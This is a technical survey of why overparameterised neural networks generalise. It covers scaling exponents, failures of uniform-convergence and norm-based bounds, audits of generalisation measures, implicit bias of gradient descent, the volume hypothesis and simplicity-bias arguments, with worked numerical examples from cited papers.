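The chemistry figure comes from *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which describes the MIST models, trained on molecular data. The figure is close to 1/√n, but exponents vary widely from task to task, so the agreement does not mean that the bounds explain it.

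*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, distinguishes two sources of power laws, each of which can occur in n and in W. Bahri and colleagues call the first variance-limited scaling. When W is fixed and n grows, the loss approaches the limit that a network of that size can reach with unlimited data, and the remaining difference, which comes from random variation between samples, shrinks like 1/n. Similarly, the loss of a very wide network trained on fixed data approaches its infinite-width limit like 1/W.

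The other kind, resolution-limited scaling, occurs when the quantity being increased, parameters or examples, is the scarcer one. If the data lie close to a smooth surface of dimension D and the network is very large, the distance from a new input to the nearest of n training examples is of order n^(−1/D). When the network interpolates a smooth function between examples, its error is about the square of this distance. For noise-free data, the squared error is therefore of order n^(−4/D), which is the rate n^(−2β/D) of a polynomial fit on small cubes with β = 2. Exponents in this regime depend on the data. In the experiments, merging the classes of an image task left the exponent unchanged, while changing the images or adding noise to them had a strong effect.

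The chemistry models fit this account. Their exponent in the number of parameters was about 1, as expected if size is no longer the bottleneck. If their exponent in n, 0.54, is read as 4/D, the surface has about 7.4 dimensions, far fewer than the raw description of a molecule. This estimate assumes that the theory applies, which an exponent alone cannot confirm. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds the same pattern in solvable linear models, where the exponent always depends on the data for whichever is scarce, parameters or examples, and is 1 for the other.

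For the largest models, data and parameters have grown together, so *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers resolution-limited scaling the more relevant case. The review lists at least three explanations for this scaling. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) adds that it is unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models, partly because they explain little about training dynamics.

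Double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons. Many of these models also have fewer parameters than training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 tokens per parameter, and recommended increasing parameters and tokens in proportion.

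An exponent below one half does not contradict a 1/√n bound. The bound limits the generalisation gap for a class that stays fixed as n grows, but the measured loss also includes approximation error. Researchers also usually enlarge the network as they add data. If W grows in proportion to n, a bound of order √(W/n) stays constant, while the loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula keeps falling towards its floor.

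## Do the bounds track the measured test error?

A bound far above the test error can still be informative if the two rise and fall together when the data, the network or the training changes. Experiments have found that, for most families of bounds, they often do not, and several theorems partly explain why.

### Norm bounds that grow with n

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST samples of increasing size n. They ran SGD on each network, one example per step, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n.

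As a result, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and the PAC-Bayes norm bound of 2018 both grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error would be 2.7 times smaller and the bounds at least 4.8 times larger. A bound that counts parameters would at least fall like 1/√n. The norm bounds remove most of the dependence on W but replace it with norms that grow with n.

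Nagarajan and Kolter found that raising the margin threshold did not stop the bounds from growing with the sample size n. Measuring distance from a better reference point than the initial weights would not help either, because two networks that started from the same initial weights but trained on separate samples also ended up further apart as n grew. Training with larger batches improved the bounds, so their growth depends on how one trains the network.

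### Classifiers that generalise without uniform convergence

These results led Nagarajan and Kolter to question the method of proof. They constructed a problem in which a linear classifier generalises almost perfectly, but any bound based on two-sided uniform convergence is nearly vacuous. Such bounds limit the absolute difference between training and true error.

Each input consists of a signal and D-dimensional noise. The signal is 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1), u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and n is the number of training examples. The noise is normally distributed with variance 32/D in each dimension. The classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on every example. Its weights are then 2n·u on the signal part and the sum of y_i × (noise of example i) over all examples on the noise part.

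Suppose D = 1,024n. On a new example, the signal contributes 4y to the score and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is wrong about 0.003% of the time. On a training example, the weights already contain a copy of the noise, and the overlap between the two adds 32y, which brings the score to about 36y.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the overlap to −32y and the score to about −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample is as probable as the original because the noise distribution is symmetric. A uniform guarantee may fail on a small fraction of samples, but these must be the same for every classifier. If it holds on at least three quarters of all samples, then for at least half of all samples it holds on both the sample and its reversed version.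 It therefore applies to a classifier with a true error near 0 on a sample where its error is 100%, so it must allow a gap of nearly 1.

This holds even if the class contains only the classifiers that training returns, all of which have a tiny true error. The margin bound for linear classifiers also fails here. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the bound's main term is about 1.9 for every n.

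Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The data were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, one for each class. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate them, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n between 4,000 and 65,000 training examples. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although they had the same distribution as the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training points, which hardly affect the test error.

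Leroux and colleagues describe Nagarajan and Kolter's result as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set is vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain networks that memorise noise. But the theorem concerns particular examples, in which no classifier has a large true error. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Most importantly, it applies only to two-sided bounds. The proof relies on a classifier that has a high error on some sample but a low true error, which is a harmless gap. However, existing proof techniques all bound the absolute difference between the two errors, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in these examples.

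### Bounding a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do most of the work if one applies it to a different predictor. For a trained predictor h and a surrogate g,

gap of h = (true error of h − true error of g) + (gap of g) + (training error of g − training error of h).

A good surrogate fits the sample less closely than h but has nearly the same true error. The gap between sample error and true error can then be small for every surrogate in the class.

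In one example from Negrea and colleagues, inputs are strings of bits and a known rule determines the label. The learned classifier follows this rule except on the exact opposites of the training inputs (all bits flipped), where it is wrong. A test input is almost never one of these opposites, but the sample of opposites is as probable as the original sample, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before. They build the surrogate by redrawing the first k bits of every training input at random for each prediction. The surrogate then errs on any particular opposite only about once in 2^k predictions. With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits per example gives a bound of about 1.4% on the expected gap of the original classifier.

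They also treat the minimum-norm regression behind benign overfitting, where the surrogate is the fit to noise-free labels. The surrogate's squared training error on the noisy sample is about the noise variance σ². Under the conditions of Bartlett and his co-authors, the surrogates' generalisation gap vanishes uniformly, and the true error of the original predictor tends to σ², the lowest possible value. They bound the difference between the two true errors with a separate result from Bartlett and his co-authors. The bit-string example needs no such result, because redrawing part of the data leaves the expected true error of any learned predictor unchanged. To use the same construction for a deep network, one would still have to bound the surrogate's training error and its generalisation gap.

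### Bounding only the predictors that fit exactly

Another reply keeps the original predictor but uses a smaller class of predictors. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies benign overfitting in linear regression with a few signal features and very many weak "junk" features, where the true error of the minimum-norm solution approaches the noise variance σ².

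The negative results hold here too. Among all weight vectors whose norm is no larger than this solution's, the largest gap between training error and true error tends to infinity. Restricting the class to the solutions that the algorithm returns does not help enough. If the signs of the junk features are reversed, the learned weights predict the opposite of each label's noise, which gives a squared error of 4σ² on that sample. The true error is σ², so a two-sided bound must allow a gap of at least 3σ², three times the actual gap.

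The bound becomes exact if the class contains only short weight vectors that fit the training data perfectly. If their length is at most α times the minimum, the largest true error among them tends to α²σ², so a solution 10% longer than necessary has a true error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. The gap can be large for short vectors that do not fit the data and for long vectors that do. The theory of noise-free learning has used this kind of restriction since the work of Vapnik and Valiant.

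Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with any normally distributed inputs. Among weight vectors of length at most B that fit the data exactly, the true error is at most

(1 + γ) · B²T / n,

where T is the expected squared length of an input, counting only the weak directions, and γ is a correction that shrinks with n. The earlier example of benign overfitting had 1,000 examples, five strong directions and 100,000 weak ones with T = 10. If the signal has length 1 and σ² is 1, the minimum-norm solution has a squared length of about 101.5. Without the correction, the bound is 1.015, the same as the error calculated earlier. The constant in γ may be as large as 66, however, so with five strong directions the theorem applies only beyond about 22,000 examples.

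Peter Bartlett and Philip Long proved in 2020 that no tight bound on excess risk can depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. This result doesn't apply to the bound of Koehler and colleagues, which uses the fact that the training error is zero. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends the guarantee to predictors with non-zero training error, including ridge regression with any penalty. Nathan Srebro and others proved a general bound of this type in 2010 with a factor of up to 200,000·log³ n, but this argument needs a factor of exactly 1. These sharp results assume linear models and normally distributed inputs, and none covers a deep network.

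### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound with poor constants might still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) by training over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. For each network they computed more than 40 "generalisation measures", some of which were bounds without their constants and others quantities supported only by promising experiments.

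Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation τ. Across all pairs of networks, τ is the share in which the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap, so it runs from −1 to 1. A measure that recorded only the depth of the network, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would reach τ = 0.362, which means ranking about 68% of pairs correctly. Because a measure can score well this way, they also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results. The depth-only measure scored 0.11 on this test.

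Many norm-based measures correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, so larger values tended to go with smaller gaps. The bound based on the product of spectral norms did particularly badly. Measures of sharpness, including PAC-Bayes measures based on how much noise the weights tolerate, did best overall. Some measures of the training process, such as its speed and the noise in the gradients, were also predictive.

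Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average performance. A theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it covers, and a good average can hide complete failure in some of them. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, varying width, depth, learning rate and sample size, and scored each measure by its worst case. By that score, no measure did better than a coin flip. For at least one kind of change in the settings, each measure was wrong every time about whether generalisation error would rise or fall.

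Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger sample. None reliably predicted the effect of changes in width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures were right in a large fraction of cases. Norm-based measures did best when only the learning rate changed. The good results for sample size seem to contradict those of Nagarajan and Kolter, who trained with one example per step. Their bounds behaved better with larger batches, so batch size may explain part of the difference.

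A linear classifier trained to have the largest possible margin shows why a norm can predict error without causing it. The length of its weight vector gives a valid bound on its error, and this bound may be close to the true error. But doubling the weights after training changes none of its predictions. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that the norm is an effect of the data and the training method, so one cannot expect the bound to hold after changing the norm directly.

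### Small changes in training

In *Position* (October 2025), Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis tested whether measures stay stable when the training changes but the test error barely does. They call a measure fragile if it fails this test. Their main example is the path norm, which might be expected to be stable because rescaling individual ReLU units doesn't change it. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images and computed a version of the path norm that uses squared weights and includes the factor 1/√n.

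| Optimiser | Learning rate | Typical size of the path norm | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10^5 | falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1 | both rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10^5 to 10^6 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error followed a similar curve in all three cases. Judging by the path norm, one would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how learning scales with n, depending on a choice that hardly affects the test error. Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression, where how a norm of the solution grows with n depends on which of the exact solutions training picks. The optimiser and the learning rate may change a deep network's implicit bias in a similar way.

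The effect of label noise on the path norm also depended on the learning rate. With 10,000 examples and SGD, increasing the share of wrong labels lowered the path norm at a learning rate of 0.001 but raised it at 0.1. The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all their training data. It grew from about 0.01 to about 1 during training with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, but declined slowly with SGD.

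Part of this drift has no effect on the function the network computes. If a network normalises the signals in its hidden layers, multiplying the weights by a constant does not change its predictions. Zhang and Louis prove that training such a network with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay produces the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. In an experiment on MNIST, this schedule raised the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed almost constant.

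They also computed an instability score. They trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds, then compared networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The table converts the scores into the typical factor by which a measure differs between two such networks.

| Measure | Typical factor |
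|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to each weight | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise for all weights | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10^28 |

The last figure reflects the depth of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, since small differences multiply across their layers. For a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the factor was about 40. The first row shows that a stable measure isn't necessarily useful. The number of parameters is perfectly stable because it is the same for any training method, but it can't be used to tell which networks generalise.

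### Do the measures reflect how hard the data are?

The PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise for all weights has a different weakness. It is

√( (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n ),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and σ is the amount of noise that the network tolerates. It changes less with the optimiser than the path norm does, and earlier studies ranked it among the best measures. For ResNet-50, however, it gave almost the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at every sample size. The actual test errors differed widely, and they fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10.

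Zhang and Louis also analysed the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which combine the compressed network's training error with a KL term that measures its description length. The KL term barely changed as n grew on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the compressed network's training error was large and rose with n until it nearly matched the network's test error. The bound is therefore close to the test error mainly because the compressed network fits its training data poorly, whereas the original network fits it almost perfectly.

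In each of these tests, the compressed network stores a fixed number of coordinates (3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10), which by itself keeps its description at a similar length and helps explain the flat KL term. The complexity penalty still shrinks as n grows, since the bound divides the KL term by n. But a flat KL term does not capture how the difficulty of learning changes with more data.

The marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis did better on these tests. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. It ranked the three datasets correctly, followed the slopes of their learning curves, and rose smoothly with the share of wrong labels. For technical reasons, Zhang and Louis computed it on two-class versions of the data, so its curves are not directly comparable with those of the other measures.

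A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so applying the same pixel permutation to every MNIST image should make no difference to it. Its test error stayed near 3%, and the bound stayed at 14.2%. For ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, the same shuffle raised the test error from about 2% to 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%. When each image had its own random permutation, which destroys the signal, both networks performed close to chance, and the bounds rose to 53.2% for the fully connected network and 50.4% for ResNet-50. Across training settings, the path norm of ResNet-50 ranged from 0.016 to 3,375.

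The bound is this stable because it depends only on the architecture and the training data. For the same reason, it cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or the features that a network learns. Louis helped to develop this bound, so it would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat the comparison.

### Objections to the audit

Zhang and Louis answer researchers who regard sensitivity to the optimiser as a strength because the optimiser affects which solution training finds and how well it generalises. They agree that a measure should respond when the learned function changes, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude while the predictions or the test error stay nearly the same. This reply is strongest for the experiment with the growing learning rate, in which the function is provably identical. It is weaker for the other tests, because two networks with equal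 test error may still make different mistakes.

Others argue that better versions of the measures already exist, such as sharpness adjusted for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis answer that they tested several improved versions and still found reversals. But their own scores partly support the objection. The PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to each weight typically differed by only 9% between networks with similar test error, less than any other measure in the table except the number of parameters.

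The third objection is that the marginal-likelihood bound is an unfair standard. Networks in practice have finite width, are often trained on altered copies of their data, and may learn features that no Gaussian process captures. Zhang and Louis reply that they use the bound only for calibration. They recommend repeating the audit in settings where feature learning matters, where the bound might fail and a measure based on the trained weights might succeed.

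### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that no bound for overparameterised classes can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

Their first result concerns bounds computed from the training sample and the learned function, such as margin bounds. For example, suppose there are far more possible inputs than training examples, all inputs are equally likely, and the class contains every way of labelling them with two classes. The true labelling is chosen at random. One algorithm happens to return exactly this labelling, so its true error is zero. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the sample, so its true error is about 50%. In both cases, the learned function is a random labelling that fits the sample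 perfectly, so a bound that uses only the function and the sample takes the same values with the same probabilities. To be valid for the second algorithm, the bound must usually be about 50% or more, which is about 50 points or more too high for the first.

Knowing the algorithm as well would resolve this example, because the two algorithms differ. Stability bounds use this knowledge, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns well on a sufficiently rich set of distributions, no such bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

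Polynomials illustrate the trade-off. Let inputs and labels be whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime p. Exactly one polynomial of degree below n passes through any n examples with different inputs, and the learning algorithm returns that polynomial. The algorithm recovers the true function exactly if that function is a random polynomial of degree below n, but is wrong on almost every new input if the function is completely random. The n training labels are uniformly random in both cases, so no calculation on the sample can determine whether the true error is close to 0 or close to 100%.

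If an algorithm ignores the data, its training error is a good estimate of its true error on any distribution, but it learns nothing. A more useful approach is to assume something about the data. For example, if the true function is known to be a polynomial of degree below n, a bound of zero is correct. The smoothness conditions behind minimax rates are also assumptions of this kind. The Occam and marginal-likelihood bounds are valid without such assumptions, but they are tight only when the labels follow a pattern that the chosen code or prior favours.

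Holding out examples also gives a tight bound on any distribution, but it reduces what the algorithm can learn. In the polynomial example, one could fit a polynomial of degree below n/2 to half the data and check it on the other half. This would immediately expose a completely random function, but the algorithm could then recover only polynomials with half as many coefficients.

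## Why do networks with more parameters than examples generalise?

An overparameterised network can fit its training data in many ways, some of which predict new data badly. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, studies a version of LeNet with over 10,000 parameters and very few training images. In a talk on the paper, Chiang and colleagues point out that some weights classify every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images incorrectly. Ordinary training does not end at such weights, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit the training algorithm, and others credit the architecture. Others argue that existing theory already explains it, or that the explanation lies in the data and the features that networks learn from them.

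### What gradient descent prefers

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to pick some solutions over others that fit equally well. The standard example is the minimum-norm solution that gradient descent finds in linear regression.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the classifier with the largest margin for its length. The logistic loss of an example with margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector after all predictions are right. Each example enters the gradient with a factor of about e^(−m). If the weight vector has length 10, and two examples have margins of 1 and 1.5 per unit of length, the first example's factor is about 150 times the second's. As the weights grow, the examples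 closest to the boundary therefore increasingly determine the direction. Convergence is slow, with the remaining distance shrinking only like 1/ln t over t steps. The margin bound for linear classifiers, which does not contain the number of parameters, is smallest for this solution.

In matrix factorisation, a common testbed for deeper networks, gradient descent appears to favour low-rank solutions. The task is to complete a table from some of its entries by writing it as a product of two matrices and fitting the known entries with gradient descent. Many completed tables agree with the known entries. If the weights start close to zero, each singular value of the product grows at a rate proportional to its current size and to how steeply the loss falls as it grows. Suppose two singular values start at 0.001 and the loss falls twice as steeply for one of them. When that one reaches 1, the other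 is still only about 0.03, and with a product of three matrices it would be about 0.006. Training can therefore fit the known entries with a few large singular values while the rest are still small. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites several papers that show such a bias in linear networks, which have no ReLUs.

For ordinary deep networks, nobody has found a comparably exact description of which solutions gradient descent tends to reach. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the theoretical understanding of generalisation in deep learning as still limited. Different biases can also conflict. Small learning rates bias training towards weights of low norm, and large ones towards flat minima. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues found that changing the learning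 rate trades one property for the other. They also proved that neither bias alone minimises the generalisation error for a simple regression task and a linear network with diagonal weight matrices.

### Networks found without gradients

Chiang and colleagues tested whether networks need gradient descent to generalise well. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until a network classifies all the training images correctly. They used between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The random networks reached about the same test accuracy as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling the weights. When the comparison did not match networks by this loss, the SGD-trained ones did much better.

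Chiang and colleagues explain the similarity with the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that don't, so almost any search is likely to find them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) connects volume to flatness, since a minimum twice as wide as another in each of W directions has 2^W times the volume. For 1,000 parameters, that is a factor of about 10^301. The paper also cites measurements in which minima from training on wrong labels had much smaller volumes.

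Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced much of the similarity to a poor starting point for SGD. Initial weights between −1 and 1 make the network's outputs large, so once SGD classifies every training image correctly, the loss is already tiny, the gradients almost vanish, and training effectively stops with small margins. Guess and check does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change its predictions. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from this starting point and 96.3% from a standard initialisation, while guess and check reached 82.8%.

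Peleg and Hein also continued training with SGD from random networks that already fitted all the training images, and test accuracy improved in almost all cases. The networks that generalise best must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the images. Widening the network improved test accuracy with SGD but left it about the same with random sampling, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers lowered test accuracy with random sampling, and either lowered it or left it unchanged with SGD, so they attribute this effect to the architecture. They do not conclude that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most 32 images.

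Guess and check cannot handle many more examples, because the chance that a random network fits the data falls roughly exponentially with the number of examples. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to reach 600 images in ten classes. The algorithm takes a random walk through the weights and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The corrections needed to visit all combinations equally often give an estimate of how many weight settings produce each one. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, and some runs took more than 600 hours.

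The table gives their results for the smallest network, which has 75,958 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among the settings that fit all the training images. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data | Training images | Random (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
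| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow. For most of their networks, the difference in accuracy between gradient descent and random sampling shrank with more data, though for a deeper network on MNIST it rose again between 300 and 600 images. However, random sampling on MNIST made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The experiment therefore supports a large role for the architecture, but it does not show that the advantage of gradient descent disappears.

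Wider networks improved random sampling in most cases here, whereas in matrix factorisation random sampling provably generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. No general rule about width or depth has emerged from these comparisons.

### Why random weights give simple functions

Even random networks generalise far better than chance, so the architecture must favour some functions over others. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis demonstrated this in 2019 with a small network that had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of 10 billion random networks would almost certainly contain no function twice. Instead, a few functions appeared repeatedly, and the functions' probabilities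 varied by many orders of magnitude. The frequent ones were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could describe their outputs briefly.

A bias towards simple functions matters because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Suppose, as an idealisation, that there are 2^K functions of each complexity K from 0 to 128. A function drawn uniformly would have a complexity of 100 or less only about four times in a billion. If each function's probability is instead proportional to 2^(−K), the two exponentials cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, so a draw has a complexity of 100 or less about 78% of the time.

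Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, find that the bias of deep networks towards simple functions exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions as they become more complex. They also vary this bias by changing the size of the initial weights, which determines whether signals from similar inputs move closer together from layer to layer (the ordered regime) or further apart (the chaotic regime). Chaotic networks have a weaker bias towards simple functions and generalise worse.

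Mingard and colleagues predict which function training will produce by multiplying each function's prior probability by an estimate of its chance of fitting the training data. For Boolean functions, the predictions closely matched the networks that SGD found. On this account, SGD behaves much like a draw from the Bayesian posterior, and generalisation requires both a simplicity bias and data with a simple pattern. If 64 of the 128 inputs are training examples, 2^64 functions fit them, and a function drawn uniformly from these gets half of the other inputs wrong on average. A simplicity bias improves on this only when the target is fairly simple. The main difficulty with this account is scale, because nobody can enumerate the functions of a large image classifier. Peleg and Hein also show that SGD can differ greatly from random sampling.

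*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that redundancy in the weights produces a bias towards simple functions. It assumes that a narrow "teacher" network generates the labels, and that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. A wider "student" network computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's units and the outgoing weights of all the others are zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any value. Far more settings of the weights therefore compute a simple function than compute one that uses every unit.

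Let p be the probability that a random student computes the teacher's function. If

n ≥ ( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε,

a random student that fits all n examples has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument resembles the finite-class bound. Guess and check draws about 1/p networks before it meets one that fits, so it effectively chooses from a class of that size.

For a student with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units and a teacher with 10 hidden units, both with 8-bit weights and no biases, ln(1/p) is at most (784 × 10 + 1,000) × ln 256, or about 49,000. About 490,000 examples are then enough to guarantee a true error below 10%, whereas the finite-class bound for all 785,000 weights requires about 44 million. Doubling the student's width raises the first figure by only about 55,000. Buzaglo and colleagues also show that, among networks that fit the training data, the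 share that generalise badly falls exponentially with n.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend this to continuous weights, where exact copies of the teacher have zero volume. They show that small changes to the copies still compute almost the same function, so the copies together with their neighbourhoods fill a positive volume. Suppose a network of width w₀ and depth L₀ explains the data, and we draw a network of width N and depth L uniformly from those that fit all n examples. Its share of wrong predictions is then at most of order

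w₀ L₀ N L / n,

up to logarithms. With w₀ = 10, L₀ = 2, N = 1,000 and L = 10, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The result adapts to the smallest network that explains the data, even though nobody needs to know its size.

When no small network explains the data, the guarantee weakens. For targets of smoothness 2 with ten inputs and no noise, halving the average error takes 2,048 times as much data at Madhow and Wang's rate. The minimax rate for noisy data requires only 128 times as much. If a share η of the labels is wrong, Madhow and Wang's bound is of order Nη for a network of width N, so at width 1,000 it is vacuous unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. They call their random procedure the "dumbest possible" learning rule and note that nobody can run it in practice. They use it to separate the effect of the architecture from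 that of the optimiser.

### A preference in place of a limit

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. In his view, a model can generalise with a very flexible function class and a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some functions that rules out none. He thinks the mistake was to assume that the class must be small.

His simplest example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the degree. When trained to fit data closely, it uses mostly the low-degree terms if the data follow a simple curve, and adds higher-degree terms only when the fit requires them. It can also fit pure noise, so it shows benign overfitting without a neural network. A Gaussian process reproduces Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly wrong labels. It fits CIFAR-10 exactly whatever the share of wrong labels, and its test error rises steadily with that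 share. Double descent also appears in linear models.

Wilson holds that the countable-class (Occam) and PAC-Bayes bounds already describe this behaviour, because they do not depend on the size of the class. He chooses a prior in which a function's probability falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this length, the Kolmogorov complexity, but the size of any compressed file that encodes the function is an upper limit. A flexible model that compresses well after fitting its data therefore has a guarantee on its error on new data, and Wilson cites evidence that larger networks often have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

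His strongest numerical example is the 16.6% bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10. That bound uses a prior trained on part of the data, so it resembles a test on held-out examples. It supports a general simplicity preference less than a bound with a prior fixed in advance would.

Noisy labels show another limit of these bounds. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, and a network fits all of them. Its description must identify the wrong labels, which takes at least 0.469 bits per example on average. The Occam bound, even in its sharpest form for zero training error, therefore cannot fall below about 28%. The lowest possible error on new, equally noisy labels is 10%, and theorems on benign overfitting show that some linear models that fit every label come close to it. The Occam bound is consistent with benign overfitting, but it does not predict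 how little the fitted noise can raise the error.

Wilson also uses guess and check as evidence that the bias of stochastic optimisation is unnecessary. Peleg and Hein's results weaken this point, since random sampling did much worse than well-initialised SGD. His other evidence is that large residual networks trained by gradient descent on the full data set performed nearly as well as those trained with SGD. This shows that the randomness of SGD is not essential, but it does not rule out a bias that all forms of gradient descent share.

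### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes the simplicity of a class of functions from the simplicity of an individual function. Classical theorems guarantee generalisation for a class of low capacity, as measured by its VC dimension, even if every function in the class is complicated. Newer explanations instead appeal to individual functions of low norm, high smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem connects these properties to generalisation, and that calling them "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

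They add that whether a single function is simple depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a long description in one language can have a one-bit description in another.

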